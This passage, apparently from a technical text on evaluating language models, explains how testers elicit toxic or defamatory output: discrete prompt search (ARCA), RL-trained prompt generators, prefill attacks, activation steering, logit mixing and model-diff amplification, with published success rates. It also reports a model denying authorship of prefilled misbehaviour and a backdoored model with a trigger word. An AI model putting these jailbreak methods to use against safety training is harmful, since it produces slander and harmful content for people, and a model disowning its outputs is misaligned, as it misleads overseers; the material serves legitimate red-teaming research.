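Once the tester has a target, a written criterion and a judge, they can search for an input that makes the tested model accuse Varnholt. They can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ prompts of just five tokens. Hardly any of these lead to the accusation. Programs search in two main ways. Some repeatedly change the tokens of a single prompt to make the wanted output more likely. Others train a second language model to write prompts, which takes a lot of computation at first but little for each new prompt afterwards.

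### ARCA's objective

ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) belongs to the first kind. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* and tested it on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early open models that continue a text rather than chat. Later searches are stronger, but ARCA is a good introduction because its steps are easy to follow.

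ARCA looks for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together. The tester writes a function $\phi(x, o)$, called the auditing objective, which scores how well a pair fits what the tester is looking for. For Varnholt, $\phi$ might reward prompts that begin with her name and contain nothing rude, and outputs that call her a criminal. The task is then

$$\max_{x,\,o}\ \phi(x, o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = o$$

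where $f(x)$ is the text that the model produces from $x$ by greedy decoding. Without the constraint the task would be trivial, because the program could pair any polite prompt with any insult.

The trouble with this constraint is that it is all or nothing. A prompt that almost produces the accusation fails just as completely as a soup recipe does, so the program cannot tell which of two failures came closer. ARCA therefore drops the constraint and adds the log-probability of the output to the score:

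$$\max_{x,\,o}\ \phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. A change to the prompt that raises the probability of the accusation from one in a billion to one in a million now counts as progress, even though greedy decoding would still produce a different output.

If $p(o \mid x)$ rises above one half, the original constraint must hold. This probability is the product of the output's token probabilities, none of which exceeds one, so each token must have a probability above one half, and greedy decoding will pick it. Much lower values often suffice. If the output has two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, the product is only 0.12, but greedy decoding still produces both if each is the most likely token in its position.

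### One token at a time

ARCA fills the prompt with random tokens, and the output too if the tester has not fixed it. It then takes one position, keeps the others unchanged, and looks for the token there that would raise the score most. It repeats this across the positions until greedy decoding gives the output and $\phi$ is high enough, or until it reaches a limit, which Jones and colleagues set at 50 rounds.

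Scoring every token in the vocabulary exactly would take one run of the model per token. ARCA instead ranks them all with an estimate that takes little compute, computes the exact score for the 32 highest-ranked, and keeps the token that scores best.

The estimate is where ARCA differs from its predecessors. They used a gradient, which predicts how the score would change if the token at a position changed. For a token in the output, the gradient of the log-probability captures how the token affects the words after it, but not how likely the token is to follow the words before it. At the last position no words come after, so this gradient is zero and gives no guidance at all. ARCA splits the log-probability for a candidate token $v$ at position $i$ of the output into two parts:

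$$\log p(o_{1:i-1}, v \mid x) + \log p(o_{i+1:n} \mid x, o_{1:i-1}, v)$$

The first part covers the output up to and including $v$. One run of the model gives its exact value for every candidate, since a language model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The second part covers the rest of the output. ARCA estimates it by averaging the gradients at 32 randomly chosen tokens, because an estimate from the gradient at one token is often inaccurate for very different tokens.

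Suppose the prompt is "Mayor Varnholt is a" and the output has room for two tokens. The first part favours words that naturally follow "is a", and the second favours words likely to be followed by an insult. A word such as "lying" scores reasonably well on both.

### Reproducing a fixed toxic string

In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues chose the outputs in advance. From 1.8 million online comments, they kept those that at least half of the human raters had called toxic, then grouped the short ones by length into 68 strings of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. For each string, they searched for prompts of two to eight tokens, with five runs from different random starts. Prompts could not contain the output's tokens or near copies of them, so ARCA could not succeed by having the model repeat an insult.

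Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with two other optimisers. AutoPrompt ranks tokens by a single gradient, and GBDA adjusts a set of probabilities over tokens, then takes the most probable token at each position. All three methods failed more often than they succeeded on three-token strings. The researchers also report a normalised success rate, which for three-token strings on GPT-2 was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

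"Normalised" means that the rate counts only strings that at least one run of at least one optimiser produced. Some strings may not be the greedy continuation of any prompt, so counting them would unfairly penalise the optimisers. But the normalised rate also excludes any string with a working prompt that all three optimisers missed, and nobody knows how many of the excluded strings are of each kind. If the optimisers together solve 40 strings out of 100, and ARCA succeeds in 58% of its runs on those 40, its success rate over all 100 is about 23%.

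A weak optimiser tested alone could even look strong on this measure. If it solved only six of the 592 strings, each in three of five runs, its normalised rate would be 60%. ARCA can still be compared with its rivals because all three rates leave out the same strings, and it did about twice as well as AutoPrompt. But it would be a mistake to read 58% as the share of toxic strings that GPT-2 can be made to produce, or the other 42% as the share that it can't.

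### Harmless openings, abusive endings

In another experiment ARCA chose the output as well. The objective asked for a prompt without toxic words that led to a toxic continuation. Jones and colleagues first tried a neural toxicity classifier as part of $\phi$, but the search found text that fooled the classifier without being toxic, the problem of a search finding the judge's mistakes. They replaced it with a cruder score that rates each token by itself and adds up the results:

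$$\phi(x, o) = \sum_i \log\big(1 - p_{\text{tox}}(x_i)\big) + \sum_i \log p_{\text{tox}}(o_i)$$

Here $p_{\text{tox}}$ is the probability, according to a classifier, that a single token is toxic. Because the score ignores combinations of words, the search can no longer exploit the classifier's reaction to odd ones. But the search also won't look for text whose words are toxic only in combination, such as the polite claim that Varnholt moved hospital funds into a private account.

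A pair counted as a success if every prompt token had a toxicity below 0.01 and at least one output token was above 0.5. ARCA found such pairs reliably on both models, while AutoPrompt found none. Jones and colleagues then searched for outputs about celebrities by fixing the start of the prompt to a celebrity's name followed by "is a" or "has a". They also added a term to the search objective that favours natural wording. GPT-2 completed the resulting prompts with obscenities and with false accusations of murder and sexual crimes.

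These prompts were harmless only according to the score. One about a former American president already contained words meaning "suspected" and "underage", and GPT-2 added the sexual offence. No single word in the prompt was toxic, but a person reading it would guess how the sentence would end. In a test about Varnholt, a human reader should therefore check the prompt as well as the reply. If the prompt already hints at a theft from a hospital, the tested model has contributed much less to the slander.

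The same issue arises in reverse in the experiment with the names of the 100 US senators, where ARCA searched for any prompt that made the model output a given senator's name. It succeeded in 72% of runs on GPT-2 and 58% on GPT-J, compared with 58% and 50% for AutoPrompt. Some prompts led to plain factual errors, such as matching a senator with the wrong state. In a few cases, the search put an insult or a crime in the prompt and the model added only the name. A judge that read only the output would miss the defamation, which comes from the prompt and the name together.

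### Training a model to write the prompts

ARCA starts from scratch for every goal and needs the model's gradients. A trained prompt generator can avoid both limitations. It writes prompts, the tested model answers them, a judge scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the generator towards prompts whose answers score well.

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, trained such a generator against GPT-2-xl, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They collected 80,000 sentences from the model and used an existing toxicity classifier, in place of human raters, to label a varied selection of them. They then trained five new classifiers on these labels and used them to reward the generator. The existing classifier rated less than 1% of GPT-2-xl's unprompted sentences as toxic. When the trained generators wrote the prompts, it rated 31% of the continuations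 as toxic, averaged over two training runs.

Several choices make this large rise look larger or more certain than it is. A text counted as toxic if the classifier gave it a probability of just 0.1. The classifier that measured the result had also labelled the data the reward was based on, so the generators may have learned some of its errors. The baseline was unprompted text, whereas the generators had learned to write about women, gay men and the police. Ordinary sentences on those subjects would probably also have led to more toxic continuations than no prompt. Comparing the results with those from such sentences would show how much of the rise came from the search and how much from the subject.

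Casper and colleagues also ran an experiment on false statements, which is closer to the accusation against Varnholt. People labelled 20,000 statements by GPT-3 as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The researchers then trained a prompt generator with a reward based on these labels. The share of GPT-3's statements classified as false rose from 30% to 74%, and the prompts shifted towards American politics. As a control, the researchers trained another generator with a reward based on an existing collection of true and false claims. The share classified as false reached 95%, but the statements showed no tendency to be false, and many were violent or nonsensical and made no checkable claim. The control generator was therefore worse at eliciting false statements, despite its higher percentage.

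The 74% figure has its own weakness, because the classifiers that supplied the reward also produced the figure. Hardly anyone knows Varnholt's record, so common knowledge would not help much with her either, and a judge for that test needs to be given the facts.

### Keeping the prompts varied

A generator rewarded for successful prompts may keep repeating one that works, a problem called mode collapse. Casper and colleagues countered it by also rewarding prompts for differing from the others in the same batch. When they removed that reward in the toxicity experiment, the prompts shrank to little more than the words "would" and "you", and none of the continuations was toxic. So in this experiment, the generator needed the diversity reward to find any toxic text, as well as to find different kinds of it.

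Newer generators still have to balance varied prompts with toxic replies. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains a generator first for variety and then for toxicity. Lee and Lee compared it with four other generators on a Llama model with one billion parameters, using Perspective API to score toxicity. ToxiPrompt reached a toxicity of 0.651, compared with 0.610 for the best rival and 0.158 for the oldest approach, which rewards curiosity. ToxiPrompt's prompts also overlapped much less in wording.

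This is a good result on a very small model, but the variety measures compare words and word pairs, so a hundred prompts could score as varied while all insulting the same group. That may be fine for a test of one target, since the tester wants many different prompts that lead to the accusation against Varnholt. A developer who wants to know which groups are at risk should also count the targets and kinds of insult.

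### Starting from the wanted answer

Casper and colleagues rewarded any toxic text. A tester interested in one particular accusation can instead give the generator that accusation and train it to write a prompt that makes the tested model produce it. Du, Li and colleagues (2024) built such a generator in *Atoxia*. The reward is the log-probability that the tested model gives to the chosen answer, so a failed attempt still earns partial credit, as in ARCA.

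Atoxia generates both a question and the opening words of the answer, because safety-trained models tend to refuse the question alone. The model being tested then continues from this opening, called a prefill. A success therefore does not show that a user who typed only the question would get the same answer. Against Llama 2 7B, Atoxia succeeded on the first attempt for 18.3% of the test goals and within ten attempts for 41.4%. Most of these goals were requests for help with harmful acts rather than insults.

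Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a generator, which they call an investigator, without the prefilled opening. For exact strings, the investigator learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1 H - \beta_2 C$$

where $y$ is the wanted string and $x$ the investigator's prompt. The term $H$ measures how varied the prompts are, and $C$ how unnatural the tested model finds them, so the investigator loses reward for gibberish. After training, it can write prompts for strings it has never seen, without a fresh search for each.

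Li and colleagues tried the method on 574 harmful strings, such as threats. For each string they took the best of 25 prompts, and Llama-3.1 8B then produced the exact string in 98.8% of cases. ARCA's 58% is not directly comparable, because its prompts had at most eight tokens and could not contain the output's words. The investigator's prompts could have 128 tokens, and one of the tricks it learned was to ask the model to repeat the string, which proves very little. Li and colleagues also trained later versions with a penalty for tricks that earlier versions had used. Those still succeeded more than 95% of the time, so repetition was probably not the only trick that worked.

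Their second kind of goal is more useful for a test about Varnholt. The tester writes a rubric, a question and answer that describe the wanted reply, and another language model checks whether the reply fits. Li and colleagues made 3,600 rubrics from common misconceptions, and with 25 prompts for each they got a fitting reply in about 85% of cases. In one case, the investigator's prompt was a question about which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke a bull. It did not mention the myth that red makes bulls angry, but the reply supported the myth. A tester could similarly write a rubric for whether a reply supports the claim that Varnholt stole from the hospital, and use the investigator to find a question that produces such a reply.

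Llama-3.1 8B was both the tested model and the judge in this experiment. The judge only had to decide whether a reply supported a given wrong answer, which is easier than checking facts, but an unrelated judge would have made the 85% success rate more convincing. The rate also depends on the number of prompts tried, and it rose to 93% when Li and colleagues pooled 75 prompts per rubric from three versions of the investigator.

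### Moving a prompt to another model

Companies often keep their models' internals secret, so testers develop prompts on an open model and try them on a closed one. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-3 100 three-token prompts that had made GPT-2 produce two-token toxic strings. GPT-3 produced the same string for 4% of them and the same first token for half, and about a fifth of its outputs were toxic. Jones and colleagues do not report how often GPT-3 produced toxic text after other strange three-token prompts, so it is hard to tell how many of the toxic outputs came from a weakness the two models share.

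Later attacks transferred better to other models, but very unevenly. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The investigator's prompts for harmful strings, developed on Llama-3.1 8B, worked 75.8% of the time on the larger Llama-3.3 70B, but only about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and 11.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These closed models are all old now, so the figures are not reliable estimates for current ones.

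Li and colleagues also ran a test that helps explain why attacks transfer to other models. Their original investigator had first learned from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that may include attacks written by people. They trained a second investigator on purely synthetic conversations and compared the two on 50 requests for harmful help. Both succeeded every time on Llama-3.1 8B. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success fell from 26% with the original investigator to 0% with the second. On GPT-4o, with the prompt sent as a user's message, it fell from 16% to 8%, a difference of only four requests. The drop on Claude is larger, and it suggests that some of what transferred was human know-how rather than a flaw the search had found in Llama.

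The measured success rate can depend as much on how the replies are judged as on the prompt. Du and colleagues took prompts developed on Llama 2 and tried them on GPT-4o mini, a closed model. The first attempt succeeded 39.4% of the time when a keyword list was used to judge the replies, but 13.5% when GPT-4o judged them.

If a prompt found by searching on an open model makes that model slander Varnholt but gets a harmless answer from a company's chatbot, the company has learned little about its own model. A search run directly on the chatbot might find a different prompt that works.

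### What a hit proves

If the search finds a prompt that leads the tested model to call Varnholt a thief, and human readers confirm that the reply meets the criterion, the tester has shown that the model can produce the output under the test conditions. Anyone with the same model can check this by running the prompt again, and the finding holds even if later searches turn up no other prompts.

Those conditions include the model version, the decoding settings, and which parts of the input the tester controlled. Jones and colleagues controlled every token up to the start of the output. A chatbot user can't do this, because the software inserts a marker between the user's message and the reply. Carlini and colleagues tested how much placement matters by letting ARCA add 30 tokens to a question for a chat version of LLaMA without safety training. ARCA got the model to produce the toxic string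 in 61% of cases when the tokens came after the question, but only 2% when they came before it.

Whether a prompt succeeds also depends on the decoding method. ARCA counts a prompt as successful if greedy decoding produces the output. In the earlier example, the two tokens had probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, so greedy decoding would produce them every time, but random sampling at the standard temperature would do so only 12% of the time. A tester using greedy decoding could truthfully report that the prompt always works, even though most users of a chatbot that samples its replies would never see the output.

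### Why a failed search does not prove absence

If the search finds nothing, the tested model may have no permitted input that leads to the accusation, or the search may be too weak to find one. A tester can tell which is true only by checking the search on cases where such an input is known to exist.

Carlini and colleagues used brute force to build tests on GPT-2 that were known to have a solution. They started with sentence fragments that GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way, as "Barack" leads to "Obama". They then placed up to a million different token sequences in front of each fragment and noted the rarest continuation that appeared. ARCA found a sequence that produced this continuation in 11.1% of cases. GBDA succeeded in 3.1%, or 9.5% with ten times as many tokens.

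Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a failed search should change the tester's mind. Let $q$ be the probability, before the search, that a working input exists, and let $s$ be the share of cases in which the search finds one when it does exist. After a failure, the probability is

$$q' = \frac{q\,(1 - s)}{1 - q s}$$

| Share of known cases the search solves ($s$) | Probability before the search | Probability after it fails |
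|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 50% | 47% |
| 30.6% | 50% | 41% |
| 95% | 50% | 5% |

With ARCA's pass rate, a failed search for a slander of Varnholt would be weak evidence that no input produces one. A failure can be informative if the search is good, as the third row shows. But $s$ has to be estimated from cases about as hard as the real one. Safety training makes toxic text harder to elicit than a rare word in GPT-2, so the true $s$ for a modern chatbot is likely to be lower than the same search's pass rate on GPT-2.

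Carlini and colleagues suspected that weak attacks explained their 8% success rate against Vicuna in June 2023, and a result from the following month supported them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reported a stronger search that made Vicuna produce 88 of 100 harmful strings word for word. The two studies used different strings and conditions, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the July result showed that the low success rate in June was not proof of Vicuna's safety.

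AI agents that plan their own investigations can also miss what they are looking for. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested an agent on a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The agent found the goal in 13% of its runs, partly because it kept pursuing its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%.

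Trained generators have particular trouble finding rare behaviours. If the first thousand prompts all get a polite answer about Varnholt, they earn the same reward, and the generator has nothing to learn from. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on follow-up work to the investigators, describes one remedy. The researchers sample replies from a separate model and use them to calculate a lower bound on how likely the tested model is to show the behaviour. This gives the generator a smoother reward, so it can improve before its first success.

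The choice of search still matters on recent models. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that on two current open-weight models, one trained search failed to elicit several behaviours that another search elicited. On closed models, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI's trained attacker reliably breaks the company's models up to GPT-5.5 and finds more successful attacks than human testers do. It looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, so its success is little evidence of how easily those models would produce other harmful outputs, such as slander of a mayor. Still, when human testers fail to find a successful attack, that does not show that none exists.

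There is also a theoretical reason to expect that some prompt will help. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) summarises a 2023 argument by Wolf and colleagues that, for any behaviour with a non-zero probability, there are prompts that make it more likely. The summary does not specify how much more likely, or how long the prompts must be. A prompt that raised the probability of the accusation from one in a billion to one in a million would fit the argument but be of little use to an attacker.

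To prove that a model lacks this failure, a tester would have to show that no permitted prompt raises the probability of the accusation above a stated level. Checking every prompt is feasible only for a tiny set, and Jones and colleagues list certifying that a model lacks a failure among the problems ARCA leaves unsolved. Until someone solves it, a tester whose search fails should publish the search budget, the number of restarts, the limits on the prompt, and how often the search succeeds on cases with a known answer. "We found no prompt that made the model accuse Varnholt" is much stronger evidence if the same search found 95 of 100 outputs that the tester knew were reachable.

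## Altering the model's generation to bring out the toxic output

A search for prompts can fail even when the model is able to slander Varnholt. A tester who controls how the model runs can instead interfere with how it generates the reply. The tester can write the reply's first words, change the model's internal activations, mix a second set of token probabilities into the model's own, or amplify the changes made by training. These methods can make rare text much easier to obtain, but the result is no longer quite what the model would write unaided.

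### Writing the first words of the reply

The simplest intervention is a prefill, the kind of ready-made opening that Atoxia used. If the prompt asks who Varnholt is, the tester might make the reply begin "The mayor's theft came to light when", and the model continues from there. In symbols, the tester fixes the first $k$ tokens, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model draws the next one from

$$p(y_{k+1} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

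To do this, the tester has to control the text that follows the marker that starts the model's reply. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, and some companies allow it for programmers who use their models, but a person typing into a chat window cannot.

Prefill works because safety training often makes a model likely to refuse at the start of its reply, and the prefill skips that point. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) got harmful answers this way from all 50 open-weight models they tested.

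The model writes everything after the prefill, but the prefill may be the least likely part of the reply. Suppose the model would open with those words about a theft once in 100,000 replies, and would then complete the accusation 80% of the time. The prefilled test would succeed in 80% of attempts, but without the prefill the model would produce the accusation this way in only about eight replies in a million. The judge should also see only the text the model added, as in Struppek and colleagues' experiments, because otherwise it may count the tester's words as a success.

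A model computes the same probabilities from the same tokens, whoever wrote them. But a tester usually picks an opening that the model would not have chosen, and that affects what follows. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more next tokens. In chat-trained models, entropy was three to four times lower on the model's own text than on other text. It rose when a prefill moved the reply away from the topic the model was about to discuss.

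Models sometimes abandon a prefill. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions of taste, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted the start of a line of reasoning that favoured the other answer. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases, often without reporting that anyone had tampered with the text.

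In a separate experiment, the inserted text showed the model already misbehaving. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing the text in 88% of cases. Wang and colleagues had no misbehaviour written by the model itself for comparison, so the figure may partly reflect a tendency to disown bad conduct. Either way, if a prefilled model drops the accusation against Varnholt after one sentence, the tester has learned how it continues that opening, but it might have continued the accusation for longer from an opening closer to its own style and views.

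### Steering the activations

Activation steering changes the calculation inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. To build a steering vector, Angell and colleagues run the model on a set of harmful examples and a set of harmless ones, average the activations at one layer for each set, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

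They then replace the activations $a$ at that layer with $a + \lambda v$ while the model writes, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. This takes no training but requires access to the model's internals, so in practice only the developer can do it unless the model's weights are open.

The effect depends heavily on the steering strength $\lambda$. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests without steering, and with 2%, 4% and 13% at strengths of 4, 8 and 16. A report that steering made a model comply is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the strength.

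Steering towards only one trait is also hard. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors changed how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) succeeded, mainly by interfering with refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) traced a similar effect largely to the first few tokens, where steering moves probability from refusals to compliant openings. If a vector meant to make the tested model hostile gets it to slander Varnholt, the cause may be weaker refusals rather than hostility. The harmless false claim about lime trees is a useful control here too, as is a vector built for an unrelated trait.

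In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt puts a model into exactly the same internal state as steering does. This is roughly because prompts are made of separate tokens, so they can produce only a scattered set of states, and adding a steering vector almost always produces a state outside that set. Mishra and colleagues conclude that success at steering is not evidence that a prompt could have the same effect.

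That warning is sound, but the proof does not cover how similar the outputs can be. It applies even to a vector too small to change a single word of the reply, and two different internal states can produce the same accusation. So the theorem shows that steering cannot establish whether a user's prompt could produce the slander, but it does not show that no prompt could.

Of all the interventions, strong steering produces the output that is least the model's own, because it disturbs the computation behind every token. Angell and colleagues reduce the disturbance by either blending the steered model's token probabilities with the unaltered model's or steering only the first few tokens. In the second method, the steered tokens act as a prefill, and the unaltered model writes the rest of the reply. The sampling has to stay close to the unaltered model's because they later reweight the samples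 to estimate how likely that model is to produce toxic output.

### Mixing in a second set of token probabilities

A tester can also leave the model's internals unchanged and alter only the probabilities used to sample each token. The most thorough recent example builds on *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool from Anthropic. In Bloom, one language model reads a description of a behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, and plays the user in conversations with the tested model. A judge then rates how strongly the behaviour appears in each conversation.

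Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, add two things to this process. The model playing the user revises its approach after seeing how earlier conversations scored, and the tested model's replies come from a mixture of two distributions. Both distributions come from the same model. One, $p_{\text{normal}}$, is its usual distribution given the conversation so far. For the other, $p_{\text{instructed}}$, the model also receives instructions to show the behaviour and a short prefill. With $\beta$ as the weight of the second distribution, the score for each possible next token $k$ is

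$$\text{score}(k) = \log p_{\text{normal}}(k) + \beta \log p_{\text{instructed}}(k)$$

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a token does well only if both distributions give it a reasonable chance.

Suppose a reply has reached "Mayor Varnholt is". Normally the model gives "respected" a probability of 0.6 and "corrupt" 0.001, so "respected" is 600 times as likely. When instructed to slander her, the model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5. Multiplying each normal probability by the instructed one raised to the power $\beta = 1.5$ gives $0.6 \times 0.01^{1.5} = 0.0006$ for "respected" and $0.001 \times 0.5^{1.5} \approx 0.00035$ for "corrupt", so "respected" is now less than twice as likely.

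To keep the mixture from choosing tokens that the unaltered model would almost never use, a floor blocks any token to which that model gives less than one chance in 10,000. The floor applies to each token separately, so a long reply can still be extremely improbable as a whole. The floor can also hide a real risk. If every token that could start the accusation has one chance in 20,000, the mixture will never produce the accusation, but the unaltered model would produce it for some users if it had millions of them.

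The method needs the tested model's full next-token probabilities but not its weights. Skapars and Manino tried it on four open-weight models of roughly three to four billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. They tested eight behaviours, including racial bias, dangerous medical advice and, as a harmless control, bringing up goblins for no reason. The full method scored higher than plain Bloom with the same computing time in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and some models changed places in the safety ranking.

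The largest gain the researchers highlight is in getting Qwen3.5-4B to encourage self-harm. Plain Bloom reached a "behaviour presence" of 51.0%, and output mixing alone raised it to 99.5%. Presence is the judge's average rating converted to a percentage, so 51% does not mean that the model encouraged self-harm in half the conversations. Harmless replies typically score about 10%. For both figures, the researchers made several attempts at each scenario and kept one, partly for its high rating. A different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the output mixing result 96.0% instead of 99.5%, so the result does not depend much on the choice between these two judges.

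Gains were smaller for racial bias, the behaviour closest to toxic text about a group. The full method raised presence from 60.2% to 79.1% on Qwen3.5-4B and from 65.3% to 70.1% on Gemma-4-E4B. The two combinations without a gain were both on Gemma-4-E4B, and in one of them, self-harm encouragement, presence fell from 34.6% to 32.2%. Skapars and Manino suggest that this model sometimes refused even when instructed to show the behaviour, so the second distribution added little.

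In a control experiment that dropped the normal distribution and sampled only from the instructed model, presence was 99.0%, compared with 99.5% with mixing. So hidden instructions to play a cruel character are enough to make Qwen3.5-4B encourage self-harm almost every time. Mixing produces wording that is much more probable under the unaltered model. Whether that makes the replies the model's own depends on what such a probability means.

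### Amplifying what training changed

Model diff amplification compares a model before and after a stage of training. The method comes from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by researchers at a company that studies the insides of AI models. For each possible next token, the tester takes the score from both versions and exaggerates the difference:

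$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

If training doubled the odds of "corrupt" relative to "respected", then $\alpha = 1$ doubles them again, and $\alpha = 20$ multiplies them by about a million. The tester needs the next-token scores of both versions. A developer always has these, and outsiders have them if the developer has released both.

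Goodfire tried the method on three small problems:

| Tested model | Harmful replies, unaltered | Harmful replies, amplified | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training stage | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A model with a planted trigger word, tested without it | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

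The first model was answering a person fed up with their husband, a topic unrelated to medicine. The second was asked for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. The third had been built to say it hated the user whenever a prompt contained the trigger, and amplification brought out the abuse without anyone knowing the trigger.

The OLMo experiment is the most convincing because Goodfire could check its result against the model's later behaviour. By the end of that training stage, the unaltered model made the hurtful remark in 1 of 100 replies. Amplification had therefore given early warning of a real change, though only for one request.

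The result in the first row is uncertain because the judge may have labelled some harmless replies as harmful. One published reply with that label advises getting a gun, but another only suggests staying friends with the husband for now. The unaltered rate is 1 in 10,000, so a few wrong labels could account for much of it.

The strength has to suit the pair of models. A value of 20 gave coherent text early in training, when the two versions were still very similar, but Goodfire advises a smaller value later in training. Goodfire also says that the method is for detecting behaviours and would overestimate how often they occur. Pernice and Aranguri's later *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* adapts the idea to estimate rates. Anthropic has used the method on a commercial model, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on the method.

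Amplification strengthens what training added. Safety training should have made slander rarer, so amplifying its effect would make the accusation against Varnholt even less likely. The tester has to push in the opposite direction, back towards the earlier model and beyond it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) did this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* with versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write secure code.

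They also checked whether the amplified model failed in the same way as the unaltered one. For each of 12 cases on longer pieces of code, they sampled the unaltered model many times to collect insecure programs, then counted how many of these also appeared in the amplified samples. The share was at least 90% in seven cases, but 12% or less in three. In those three, amplification produced plenty of insecure code but missed most of the insecure programs that the unaltered model had written. The same could happen with toxic text. A reversed chatbot might insult Varnholt crudely, while the unaltered one, in its rare failures, politely says that she moved hospital funds into a private account.

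### Would the model have written it anyway?

Skapars and Manino answer this partly by looking at token probabilities. They take each finished reply and ask what probability the unaltered model gives to every token in it. The geometric mean of these probabilities, for a reply of $n$ tokens, is

$$g = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

For self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B, $g$ averaged 27.5% for plain Bloom's replies, 37.1% with output mixing and 40.0% with the full method, so the wording of the elicited replies was at least as typical as that of ordinary ones. Across all eight behaviours, Qwen's elicited replies were also more typical of Qwen than of the other three models, with a mean $g$ of 41.8% under Qwen and between 12% and 19% under the others.

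It is tempting to conclude that the model would have produced these replies anyway, but $g$ can't show that. The probability of the whole reply is $g^n$. For a reply of 200 tokens with $g = 0.4$, this is

$$0.4^{200} \approx 10^{-80}$$

The unaltered model will almost certainly never produce that exact reply by chance. But this does not make the reply unusual, because ordinary replies are just as improbable individually. There are so many ways to word a long answer that any particular one is extremely unlikely. At plain Bloom's 27.5% per token, a 200-token reply has a probability of about $10^{-112}$.

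The rate of slander is the sum of the probabilities of all slanderous replies. If there are $10^{74}$ such replies with a probability of $10^{-80}$ each, the model slanders her once in a million answers. If there are $10^{78}$ such replies, it slanders her once in a hundred answers. The average token probability is 0.4 in both cases, so reporting only that average does not distinguish a very rare behaviour from a common one.

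The average can also stay high when a single unlikely token makes the behaviour rare. Suppose every token in a long reply has a probability of 0.4, except the token that opens the accusation, which has a probability of 0.0001. That token makes the whole reply 4,000 times less probable than it would be if every token had a probability of 0.4, but it lowers the geometric mean only from 0.40 to 0.38. Once the model has written the first words of a slander, the remaining tokens may each be quite probable, and they make up most of a long reply.

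Mixing also raises the average because multiplying two similar distributions favours tokens that were already likely, much as lowering the temperature does. This effect has little to do with the behaviour. When Skapars and Manino raised the temperature to offset it, the geometric mean fell from 37.1% to 31.7%, which was still above plain Bloom but with less than half of the original advantage.

The most direct test is to sample the unaltered model until its replies are as bad as the mixed ones. Skapars and Manino did this for six combinations of model and behaviour, with both methods giving a single reply to the same messages. They increased the number of plain samples per message, keeping the highest-rated, until the average rating matched that of one mixed sample. This took a median of 48.5 samples per message, ranging from 11 to 898 for self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B.

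These results support part of the claim. In all six combinations, the unaltered model produced replies that the judge rated as badly as the altered model's, within fewer samples than a popular chatbot generates in minutes. Some of these matches may be false alarms, as in any test that keeps the highest-rated of many replies. The figure of 898 comes from matching an average over 100 different scenarios, so it does not mean that one reply in 898 encourages self-harm.

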